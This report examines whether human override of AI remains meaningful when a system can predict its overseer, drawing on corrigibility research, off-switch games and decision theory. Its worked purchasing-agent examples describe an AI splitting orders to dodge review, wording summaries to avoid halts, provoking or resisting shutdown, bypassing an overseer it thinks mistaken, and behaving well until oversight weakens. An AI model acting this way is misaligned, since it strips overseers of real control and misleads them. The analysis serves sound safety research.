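# Is human override meaningful against a system that can predict it?

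## What the question asks, and the ideas it rests on

Human override is any act by which a person stops an AI system or changes what it is doing. The off switch is the simplest case, but rejecting a draft or revoking a permission also counts. Plans for controlling AI usually rely on override somewhere, because designers expect to make mistakes and want to be able to fix them once the system is running. The person or group entitled to use the override is the overseer. A system that can predict its overseer has a forecast, which is its estimate of whether and when the overseer will intervene. Asking how much an override matters when the forecast is accurate raises both a question about AI and an older question about making a choice that someone has already predicted.

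Suppose a company gives an AI agent the job of buying its supplies. The agent picks a supplier, drafts an order and puts it in a queue for two hours, during which a supervisor can halt it. If she does nothing, the order goes out. Before drafting an order, the agent uses hundreds of her past decisions to predict whether she will halt it, and it is nearly always right. She tends to halt orders to suppliers with no track record, she reads less closely on Friday afternoons, and she rarely looks at anything under $500. Her halt button still works as it did when the company installed it, but it's less clear that it gives her the control she had then.

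Public debate in 2026 has mostly been about kill switches. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In September a single objection stopped a similar Senate bill, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said the same week that a kill switch would not hold up in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). The harder case for this report is one where the switch works, someone has clear authority to use it, and the system knows beforehand what that person will do.

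### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

The usual name for a system's willingness to accept correction is corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, applied the word to a system that tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they gave the definition four parts:

- The system at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
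- It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

The purchasing agent could satisfy the first part and fail the second. It might obey every halt immediately but word its order summaries so that the supervisor rarely sees a reason to halt anything.

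To get something they could analyze mathematically, Soares and colleagues narrowed the topic to a shutdown button and a system that maximizes a utility function, which is a numerical score over outcomes. They then set five requirements for that function:

1. It gives the system an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It gives no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause the press.
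4. It gives an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the system pursues its normal goal to the full.

They knew of no function that met all five requirements, and stressed that the button was a toy model for correction in general. Only the second and third requirements directly involve a forecast, because a system has an incentive to prevent or cause a press only if it has some estimate of how likely the press is and how its own acts would change that likelihood.

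The third requirement is open to dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops it from a later three-part version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, arguing that there may be nothing wrong with a system encouraging its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. As a mild example, if the purchasing agent attaches the note "this supplier's bank details changed yesterday", it raises the chance of a halt, but the supervisor would surely want the note.

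### Why almost any goal gives a reason to avoid a halt

The argument that systems will tend to resist override runs on expected utility, the standard measure of how good an option is under uncertainty. To compute it, one takes each state the world might be in, multiplies the value of the outcome in that state by the state's probability if one acts that way, and adds up the results:

$$EU(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \text{ if } A)\, U(A \,\&\, S_i)$$

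The words "if A" matter because the chance of an outcome can depend on what one does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to treat the chance of passing as fixed, when studying raises it.

The purchasing agent can avoid the student's mistake, and this ability creates the problem. Suppose the agent scores 10 for an order that goes out and 0 for one that the supervisor halts, and it forecasts a 30% chance of a halt. Submitting the order whole has an expected score of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Splitting it into orders of under $500 each loses a bulk discount, which cuts the value to 9, but lowers the chance of a halt to 5%. The expected score is then 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, so the agent splits the order. A goal, a forecast, and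 an action that lowers the chance of a halt without giving up too much value are enough to produce this behavior, even though nobody gave the agent a dislike of supervision.

An obvious fix is to give the agent points for a halt as well. With the numbers above, the agent no longer gains by splitting the order once a halt is worth more than 6.2. But if a halt is worth more than 11.8, the agent gains by provoking one, for example by adding a suspicious item that cuts the order's value to 9 and raises the chance of a halt to 55%. Soares and colleagues proved the general version of both results. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the system has an incentive to prevent the button press, and if it is too high, to cause it. They also noted that the safe range shrinks as the agent gives up less to manipulate. In the example, the range narrows to exactly 10 when manipulation doesn't reduce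 the order's value. A good forecast plausibly reduces what the agent gives up, because it can manipulate only the orders she would actually have halted.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) contains formal results on why keeping options open tends to be optimal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains how these results apply to shutdown, using the example of an agent that can move into one of two rooms or into a shutdown state. The shutdown state leads only back to itself, so an agent that enters it can't reach any other state, and for most ways of assigning rewards the best policy avoids it. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, points out that "most" here means most reward functions under certain symmetry assumptions, not all of them.

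Several philosophers think the conclusion is overstated. Thorstad mainly objects that real systems may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want, so self-preservation could help with one goal without helping with all of them taken together. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that the claim predicts much unless one already knows the agent's goals. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, but a purchasing agent is not one of them.

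These objections seem right, but they count only against the forecast that AI systems in general will resist shutdown. They don't affect the arithmetic about the purchasing agent. Clark, who defends a version of the argument, concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction." He also limits the argument to agents that treat their goal, and their competence at pursuing it, as settled. An agent that is uncertain about its goal can instead have an incentive to allow shutdown. This is the idea behind the off-switch game, a model in which a system chooses between acting, waiting for a human who may switch it off, and switching itself off.

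### What an override can do

When the supervisor halts an order, the money stays in the account. This is the physical effect of the override, and it does not depend on what the agent believes. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation on how simple a local shutdown can be: "You literally unplug a cable." The article also describes a proposal by Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley for data-center chips that stop unless they receive a keep-alive message from the authorities every minute. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, note that such controls can act on a single chip or a whole data center, and that the broader ones do more collateral damage.

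The agent also learns from a halt that the supervisor judged the order to be a bad one. If it aims to buy what the company needs, it can use this to revise its estimate of those needs. It learns less from a halt it expected. If it was already 99% sure that she would halt the order, seeing her do it changes the estimate very little.

Finally, the prospect of a halt shapes what the agent drafts. An agent that expects the supervisor to halt orders from unknown suppliers may stop proposing them, and she may never need to use the override. Here the override works only because the agent can predict what she would halt. But the agent might drop the dubious supplier, or it might keep the supplier and leave the name out of the summary. Either way, the supervisor sees nothing she would halt. Clark's limiting case is a veto that people formally keep but can never use effectively.

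The question "does prediction weaken the override?" is too coarse. Pressing the button halts the order whether or not the agent predicted it. But prediction reduces what the agent learns from the press and increases the press's influence on what the agent does beforehand. That influence can be good or bad, depending on the agent's goals.

### Kinds of forecast

The claim that a system "can predict its overseer" leaves several things unspecified, including how accurate the predictions are. A single percentage can mislead. If the supervisor halted only two orders in a hundred, always predicting "no halt" would be right 98% of the time but wouldn't help the agent identify which orders she would halt. The important measures are how well the predictions separate the orders she will halt from the ones she won't, and whether they identify her reasons. An agent that can predict only that she will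 halt an order can withdraw it, but one that can also predict she will halt it because the supplier has no track record can rewrite it.

The supervisor may also leave some decisions to chance. If she rolls a die for each order and inspects closely only on a six, an agent that can't predict the rolls can forecast only a one-in-six chance of close inspection for each order, however well it models her. To know which orders she will inspect closely, it would have to predict the rolls themselves. Assuming it can do this is a much stronger assumption than assuming it knows her odds, and it's easy to make by accident when talking loosely about a "perfect predictor".

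It also matters whether she hears the forecast. If the agent tells her "you will halt this one", she may examine the action more closely, or allow it just to prove the forecast wrong. The agent would then have to predict how she will respond to the prediction, and if she always does the opposite of what it announces, no yes-or-no announcement will come true. Keeping the forecast secret avoids this problem, but then she can't notice that her decisions have become predictable.

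The last difference is whether the system's own acts can change what it predicts. An agent can plan around a forecast of tomorrow's rain, but it can't change the rain. A forecast of the supervisor's decision usually depends on what the agent does. For example, the agent might predict a 30% chance of a halt if it places an order whole and 5% if it splits the order into small lots. In Soares and colleagues' model, the system has a separate probability of seeing the button pressed for each first action it might take. An agent with estimates like these can choose its supervisor's decision, or at least change the odds of it, by choosing what to show her.

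### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have argued since 1969 about how to choose when a good predictor has already acted on a prediction of the choice. Robert Nozick published the standard case that year and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. The chooser knows all of this.

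| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place, so taking both pays $1,000 more in either column. The case for taking one is that people who do so nearly always get $1 million, while people who take both nearly always get $1,000.

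Evidential and causal decision theory differ in how they define the "if A" in the formula for expected utility. In evidential decision theory, it is an ordinary conditional probability, the chance of the state given that one has performed the act. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would cause. The act can't change a prediction already made, so the chance that the opaque box is full is the same either way, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever that chance is.

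With these payoffs, evidential theory favors one box once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so the two theories disagree even when the predictor is barely better than chance. Professional philosophers are also divided, with 39.0% choosing both boxes and 31.2% choosing one in a 2020 survey, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal theorist can agree that it is rational to become disposed to take one box before the predictor makes its guess, and still hold that taking one box is a mistake when the time comes to choose. The supervisor is in a similar position to the person choosing, with the agent as the predictor. By the time she opens an order, the agent has already drafted it in light of what it expected her to do. Suppose halting a slightly overpriced order would leave the warehouse empty for a week.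 Considering only that order, she does better to let it through. But if the agent can predict that she reasons this way, she may get many slightly overpriced orders just when the warehouse is running low.

### Observing and intervening

The distinction behind causal decision theory can be written in notation from the study of causal models. $P(Y \mid X)$ is the probability of Y given that one observes X, and $P(Y \mid do(X))$ is the probability of Y given that one intervenes to make X happen. The teaching text *Causal Bayes Nets and the Do-Operator* starts from a doctor's remark that people with yellow teeth have a higher rate of lung cancer. The natural explanation is that smoking causes both. Yellow teeth are therefore evidence of a higher risk of lung cancer, but painting someone's teeth yellow would not raise that risk.

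In a causal diagram, arrows run from causes to effects. Intervening on X means removing every arrow that points into X. *Supplement to Causal Models* (Hitchcock, 2018) sets this out formally. Once someone has forced X to a value, its usual causes no longer explain it, so X is no longer a sign of them.

Halts work the same way. Suppose that out of every 100 orders 80 are good and 20 are bad, and that the supervisor halts 18 of the bad ones and, by mistake, 8 of the good ones. She lets 74 orders through, of which 72 are good, so the probability that an order is good, given that she let it through, is about 97%. Now suppose the agent finds a way to submit orders when she is away from her desk, so that every order gets through. The probability that an order is good, given that the agent made sure she didn't halt it, is only 80%, because the absence of a halt no longer depends on her judgment.

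Managing the news means acting to bring about a sign of a good outcome without making the outcome itself more likely. An agent would be doing this if it slipped orders past the person who can halt them because "orders she doesn't halt are usually good." The phrase comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who used it against evidential decision theory. Soares and colleagues borrowed it to describe a flaw in one early version of utility indifference, the proposal to adjust a system's rewards so that it expects the same reward whether or not anyone stops it.

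### Five views

People who have thought about predictable overseers have reached quite different conclusions, partly because they consider different effects of the override and assume different kinds of prediction.

- A predicted override carries no information, so a system that already knows what its overseer will decide has nothing to learn by waiting for her.
- A system can steer around an override that it foresees, by choosing whichever course gets it what it is after without setting off a halt.
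- An override controls a system because the system predicts it, much as a penalty can deter without anyone having to impose it.
- A good enough predictor may act on the overseer's instruction before she gives it, stopping or going ahead as she would have told it to.
- Designers should build systems so that the forecast, however accurate, gives them no reason to do anything about the override.

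## The view that a predicted override tells the system nothing new

Suppose the purchasing agent is no longer rewarded for sending orders and instead aims at what the company needs, which the supervisor knows better than it does. It then has a reason to hold orders for her to review, even if no rule requires it. The off-switch game can be used to work out how much of that reason remains when the agent can accurately predict her decision.

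### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation with a human and a robot that aims to do what is best for the human. The robot moves first. If it chooses to wait, it proposes an action, and the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

The action has some value to the human, $U_a$, which may be positive or negative. She knows this value, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Both of them get $U_a$ if the action goes ahead by either route, and 0 if the robot ends up off. The robot's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

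$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U_a)\,U_a] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\, 0\}$$

Here $\pi(U_a)$ is the probability that the human allows an action of value $U_a$. A rational human allows the action if its value is zero or more and stops it otherwise. By Theorem 1 of the paper, $\Delta$ is never negative when the human is rational, and it is strictly positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Compared with acting at once, waiting avoids the losses from bad actions, which the human stops. Compared with switching off, waiting keeps the gains from good actions, which she allows. $\Delta$ is the smaller of these two amounts, and neither can be negative.

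If an order is worth +10 to the company with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, placing it at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the agent instead waits for a rational supervisor, she lets the order through when it is good and halts it when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The incentive to wait is 7 − 1 = 6.

This result holds only if her decision is linked to the order's value. If she halted three orders in ten at random, waiting would be worth only 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and the agent would do better to place the order at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a random shutdown to a lightning strike.

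They also describe their reasoning as exactly analogous to a known result about the value of information. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, traces that result to a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good. Under certain assumptions, someone who maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by learning something for free before choosing. But information has positive value only if it might change the choice, and information the person already has can't change it.

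The off-switch paper contains two signs of the problem. By its Corollary 1, if a robot is certain of $U_a$, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational, and even then the robot gains nothing by it. The paper also notes that a completely predictable human, such as one who almost always switches the robot off, weakens the incentive to wait. That human is predictable because she nearly always gives the same answer. A supervisor whose answers vary with the quality of the order is a harder case, because her decisions can be very informative even to an agent that forecasts them well.

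### How accurate the forecast has to be

Suppose the agent correctly predicts the supervisor's decision with probability $q$, for good and bad orders alike. It could skip the queue, place the orders it expects her to allow, and drop the ones it expects her to halt. A good order then goes out with probability $q$ and a bad one with probability $1-q$, so this policy is worth $7q - 6(1-q) = 13q - 6$. Waiting is still worth 7, which is $13(1-q)$ more.

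| Accuracy of the forecast | Value of acting on it | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| 0.9 | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 6.87 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 7 | 0 |

If $q$ is below about 0.54, the forecast is useless, because the agent does better by placing every order. Above that, the better the forecast, the less reason the agent has to wait.

At 90% accuracy, the agent wrongly drops 7 good orders out of every 100 it considers and wrongly places 3 bad ones. The dropped orders cost the company 70 and the bad ones cost it 60, which comes to 1.3 per order considered. Whether that is tolerable depends heavily on how much a bad order can cost. If it cost 2,000 instead of 20, acting on the same forecast would have an expected value of −53.7 per order, while waiting would still be worth 7. A forecast that is accurate enough for ordering office supplies may therefore be far too inaccurate for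 decisions that could ruin the company.

The off-switch game assumes that waiting has no cost, but a two-hour queue does have one. If waiting costs $c$ per order, the agent does better to skip the queue once $q$ is above $1 - c/13$. That threshold is about 99.2% accuracy for a cost of 0.1 and 90% for a cost of 1.3. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, point out more generally that a robot has to weigh the cost of asking against the value of the answer, so the best policy will sometimes be to act without asking. They don't think this is always bad, since a household robot that asked permission before touching each couch cushion would be practically useless.

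The arithmetic isn't really in dispute. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell accepts that a system sure of the human's answer has no preference between asking first and acting, but says it will ask in every other case. An indifferent system might still wait, but even a slight disadvantage to waiting would lead it to act without asking.

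The argument so far concerns systems that wait because they are uncertain. *The Oversight Game* (2025) shows that the off-switch game is a special case of a model in which the incentive to permit oversight comes from learned rewards. A forecast may remove the system's uncertainty without removing that incentive.

### Predicting the press and knowing better

So far the supervisor has made no mistakes, so an agent that can forecast her decision can also tell whether the order is good. This stops being true once she errs. If she makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, waiting is now worth 0.7 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.05 × 20 = 6.35. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) generalizes this calculation to any beliefs about the action's value, and allows the human to err more often about good actions than about bad ones.

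An agent that forecasts her decisions perfectly, including her mistakes, but has no other information about the order can do no better than copy her. It gets 6.35 whether it waits or acts on the forecast. When it predicts a halt, the probability that the order is bad is about 89%, so it should drop the order.

An agent that knows the order's true value gets 7 by ignoring her, which is 0.65 more than it would get by waiting. When it predicts that she will halt a good order, it is predicting a mistake. Both agents could predict exactly the same halts, but they would interpret them differently, and only the agent that thinks it knows better has a positive reason to get around her.

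High accuracy at predicting halts is therefore poor evidence that a system knows what its overseer values. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if a person's action would be the best one under either of two possible goals, seeing it leaves an observer uncertain which goal the person has, however rational the person is. For example, the supervisor might halt orders from unknown suppliers because she worries about fraud or about late delivery. The agent could predict all of these halts without knowing her reason. It would then have little basis for predicting whether she will halt an order from an unknown supplier that takes payment only on delivery, which addresses the risk of fraud but not of delay.

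An agent can have reason to stop deferring before it is certain of an order's value. With the payoffs above, an agent that is 70% confident that an order is good should wait for her unless she errs more than 46% of the time. As it grows more confident, it should tolerate fewer errors. If she errs 5% of the time, it does better not to wait once it is more than about 97.4% confident. Above that level, even an actual halt wouldn't change its view that going ahead is better, because it would think she was likely enough to be mistaken, given the stakes on each side, to justify overriding her.

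Neth's example has an even lower threshold. Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, treats the booking's value to her as equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always reflects what she wants, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability $\epsilon$, asking is worth $40.5 - 41\epsilon$, so Rob does better to book without asking if $\epsilon$ is above about 1.2%. Neth thinks error rates like this are realistic because people mishear, lie, and deceive themselves about what they want.

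This is consistent with Good's theorem, which covers learning Alice's answer and then choosing freely. Deferring means learning her answer and then following it, which gives up the option of ignoring it. At an error rate of 2%, Rob loses nothing by listening to her, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. Rob meets every assumption of the theorem, so an unusual way of making decisions can't explain why it doesn't defer.

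### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a reason to keep an off switch even for a robot that knows exactly what the human wants. The human may know a fact about the world that the robot doesn't, and without it the robot may choose a course the human knows to be disastrous. For example, the purchasing agent might understand the supervisor's priorities perfectly but not know that the warehouse roof started leaking this morning. A forecast based on her past decisions would then be wrong about whether she would allow today's delivery of paper.

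Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, extended the model to cases like this, where each side sees only part of the situation. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. Her AI assistant knows whether the code it has for the job is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

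| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking, since the worst result with legacy code is −1. So the best joint policy has the assistant bypassing a perfectly rational human half the time, even though both want the same thing.

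If the assistant in this example could predict her answer, it would know which version she has. It could then run the code only when the versions match, for an average payoff of 2, without ever asking her. This fits the paper's Proposition 4.3, under which a system that knows everything the human knows need never wait for her. Under the same proposition, if she knows everything the system knows, it can always wait without loss. Neither result requires either party to know the whole situation.

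The two halves of the proposition suggest that if a system can predict its overseer perfectly, designers can remedy the problem by having it tell her everything it has observed. Either of them could then make the decision equally well, so having the system wait would not lower the payoff in the model. In practice, she would need time to take in what it told her. Giving her only some of the information can also backfire. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3 but makes the assistant wait less often.

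The point about private information is a good reply to the claim that accurate forecasts make waiting pointless, because a forecast can be right 99% of the time and still fail whenever the overseer has just learned something. This reply doesn't work if the forecast is accurate in those cases too.

### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game lasts one round, so the robot can't postpone its decision until it has learned more. Yudkowsky and his colleagues think a capable system would try to postpone it. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* illustrates the argument with a system that assigns equal probability to three candidate goals. The system begins to pursue the first, sees its programmers approach the shutdown button, and infers that the right goal must be one of the other two.

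Suppose that achieving the right goal is worth 100 and achieving the wrong one is worth nothing. If the system guessed or split its efforts, the result would be worth about 50. People know the right goal but pursue it less effectively. If they would reach 60 on their own, the system does better to shut down than to guess or split its efforts. But it could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself, which is worth nearly 100. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer.

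Studying people in this way takes much the same work as forecasting what they will do. The system can also predict its own future. If it expects to end up preferring to act without its overseers, it already has a reason to avoid shutdown. Designers might try to prevent this by making the system believe that it can't learn the right goal from watching people, but that would remove its only reason to defer, which is its belief that what people do reflects the right goal.

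Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their game is limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it could, and then decide. According to Clark, deference therefore depends on what sources of information the robot has, as well as on calibration.

Freedman and Gleave found a milder version of the problem. They consider a game of 100 rounds in which the human tells the robot to shut off after its first proposal. The robot's best policy is to do nothing for the rest of that round and propose something else in the next, since it has 99 more rounds to be useful. They fix this by also letting the human answer "wait". If she could have said "wait" and still chose "shut off", the robot has no reason to expect that a later proposal would be better. They also note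 that their disobedient robots mostly pause and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human rejected.

Russell replies to Yudkowsky that continuing to observe is an action people might object to, for example because the system is using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks. If the system isn't sure they would allow this, it has a reason to ask. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell doesn't see the problem. Yudkowsky responds that a system stops looking for evidence when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain, and that it can foresee reaching this point. Russell's answer works for a system that is unsure what people would say, but a system that can forecast their response well is much less unsure, so the outcome again depends on whether it thinks their objection would be correct.

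### A system that is confident and wrong

The best defense of Russell's side is that a system needs no correction if its judgment really is better than its overseer's. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) support this with a proof in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. They compare a robot that always follows orders with one that infers from the orders what the human wants and then acts on its best estimate. If its model of the human is right, the second robot does at least as well on average, and always obeying is its best policy only if she is perfectly rational. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

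Russell adds that the system needn't be perfect. If its goal were slightly wrong but people still got 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably be much better off than on their own. Yudkowsky expects any rule that people currently know how to write down to miss human values by far more than 0.1%. According to Astral Codex Ten, they disagree about whether the system could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Russell thinks this could happen only if the system's prior gave the true values zero probability.

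Suppose the purchasing agent is certain that an order is worth +10 when it is really worth −20. It correctly predicts that the supervisor will halt the order. Its forecast also includes her 5% error rate, so it treats the halt as an error and bypasses her if it can. An agent with the same forecast but no opinion about the order would drop it. The earlier calculation showed that the agent doesn't need to be certain, because 98% confidence is enough when the supervisor errs 5% of the time. Russell's point about zero probabilities therefore gives less protection when overseers make mistakes.

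*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a worked example of such an error. A system chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the system score the −50 outcome as +54. It then prefers the risky path in either case, so no advice can change its choice. The sign error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the human's expected payoff by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, her expected payoff is negative however well she plays. Adding a shutdown instruction that the system is free to ignore doesn't help.

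Milli and colleagues found a more ordinary cause of the same problem. In their simulations, robots whose models left out some of the features the human cared about obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more. Suppose the supervisor halts orders from cheap, punctual suppliers that mistreat their workers, but the agent's model of her preferences covers only price and delivery time. Those two factors can't explain the halts, so the agent treats them as noise. It might still learn to predict them, perhaps from the suppliers' locations.

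One proposed test has the robot obey every order for an initial period and check how often its own inferences would have led it to do what the human ordered. If the match is poor, it keeps obeying. Carey describes a system that passes a test of this kind and is still dangerous. The system can't distinguish a particular good action from a bad one, so it treats them as the same action. Whenever the human chooses the good one, the system records a correct prediction, but when it is the system's turn to act, it does the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the system could ignore shutdown instructions permanently while appearing to predict the human perfectly.

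A broad prior over human values would not fix this, because the problem is how the system connects people's behavior to their values. A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's essay argues that human irrationality does little harm if the robot knows exactly how the human is irrational, but causes trouble when the robot's model of her is wrong. Neth argues that if overseers sometimes send misleading signals, designers have to specify the right prior. This is presumably as hard as specifying the right reward function, and the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers that task. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell was cautious about using the theory directly. He called assistance games, the family of models that includes the off-switch game, "first and foremost" an analytical tool, and said that current methods couldn't track the uncertainty that a truly advanced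 system would need.

Russell's reply holds for a system whose judgment is better than the overseer's, but she can't easily tell that system from one that is confident and wrong. Both predict her halts and have reasons to discount them, so she needs a halt that works whether or not the system discounts it. Carey argues for a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that works even when much of the rest of the system is faulty. In Carey's game, hard-coding obedience to the shutdown instruction raises the expected value to 0.9, because the human can direct a working system to the safe path and stop a faulty one. The benefit disappears if the faulty system can find a path that avoids the states where the human can stop it.

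## The view that a system can steer around an override it foresees

Even a shutdown mechanism that people can trust, such as Carey's verified module, protects them only when they have a reason to use it. The supervisor halts an order because she sees something in it that she objects to, so her override rules out only the plans that she both notices and dislikes. An agent that predicts her well can work out beforehand which plans those are and, if its aims differ from hers, take whichever remaining plan suits it best.

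Suppose a mistake in the purchasing agent's reward makes it favor suppliers that confirm orders quickly, which does nothing for the company. It has three plans to choose from:

| Plan | Score to the agent | Worth to the company | Would she halt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −20 | Yes |
| B | 9 | −15 | No |
| C | 6 | +10 | No |

An agent that couldn't forecast her decision would propose A, she would halt it, and the company would lose nothing. An agent that can forecast it proposes B instead, which she allows, and the company loses 15 even though the halt button works. The override lowers this agent's score by only 1 point, the difference between its highest-scoring plan and the best plan she will let through.

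Without B, however, the forecasting agent would choose C, and the company would gain 10. The strategic argument therefore depends on the claim that a plan like B will usually exist when there are enough plans to choose from.

### When a halt is worth too little or too much

Rewarding the agent for halting might seem to remove its reason to look for B. Soares and colleagues worked out how large the reward can be in a model with three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent gets the normal value of its first act, $v$. If they do, it shuts down and gets a fixed reward, $c$.

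Theorem 1 compares a default act $a^*$ with an alternative $a^-$ that is worth less by an amount $\chi$ but lowers the chance of a press by $\delta$. If $p$ is the chance that nobody presses after the default act, the difference in expected utility is

$$EU(a^-) - EU(a^*) = \delta\,[v(a^-) - c] - p\,\chi$$

The first term is what the agent gains by avoiding some presses. The second is what it loses in the cases where nobody would have pressed anyway. The agent therefore prefers the alternative whenever $c$ is below $v(a^-) - p\chi/\delta$. Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, an act $a^+$ that raises the chance of a press by $\delta$ but is worth $\chi$ less to the agent. The agent prefers that act whenever $c$ is above $v(a^+) + p\chi/\delta$.

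In the earlier example of the split order and the suspicious item, $p\chi/\delta$ is 0.7 × 1 / 0.25 = 2.8, so the limits are 9 − 2.8 = 6.2 and 9 + 2.8 = 11.8.

Those limits apply when the agent knows only the odds of a halt, and so wastes money splitting orders she would have let through whole. Now suppose it can foresee her response to each version of each order. It splits an order only when splitting prevents a halt, which gets it 9 instead of $c$. It adds a suspicious item only when the item will provoke a halt, which gets it $c$ instead of 10. The better forecast therefore narrows the safe range for $c$ to between 9 and 10, a width of 1 point instead of 5.6.

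Designers would also have to keep the payment within that range as circumstances change. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery, which gives it a new reason to stay on. A payment of 9.5 would be far too low for an order worth 40 and far too high for one worth 3. Overpaying is no safer than underpaying, since an agent that can't press the button itself might deliberately cause harm so that someone else presses it. Utility indifference is an attempt to adjust the payment automatically.

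The theorems don't show that every act fitting the pattern is sinister. Soares and colleagues mention the case of an agent that puts extra effort into making sure a new subsystem obeys shutdown commands, which might reassure the programmers enough to make a press less likely.

Their proofs also cover only agents that maximize expected utility. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved related results for a wider class of agents. Under fairly mild conditions, an agent that has a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press accordingly. Thornley argues that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference.

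A further theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, meaning the more it values later outcomes, the more it will sacrifice now to influence a later press. Say the supervisor will review the purchasing agent's permissions in ten weeks, keeping them is worth 100 to the agent, and some act today would cut the risk of losing them by 25 percentage points. The agent will sacrifice up to about 8.7 for that act if it discounts the future by 10% a week, and up to 22.6 if it discounts by 1%. This is awkward for designers because long projects need patient agents.

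### Choosing when to act

An agent can choose the timing of a plan as well as its content. Suppose it has a plan worth 100 to it, which people would stop with 95% probability today but only 20% next year. If they stop it once, it can never try again. Acting now has an expected value of 5. Waiting has an expected value of 80, plus whatever the agent gains by behaving well in the meantime. So it behaves well for as long as it expects people to be able to stop it.

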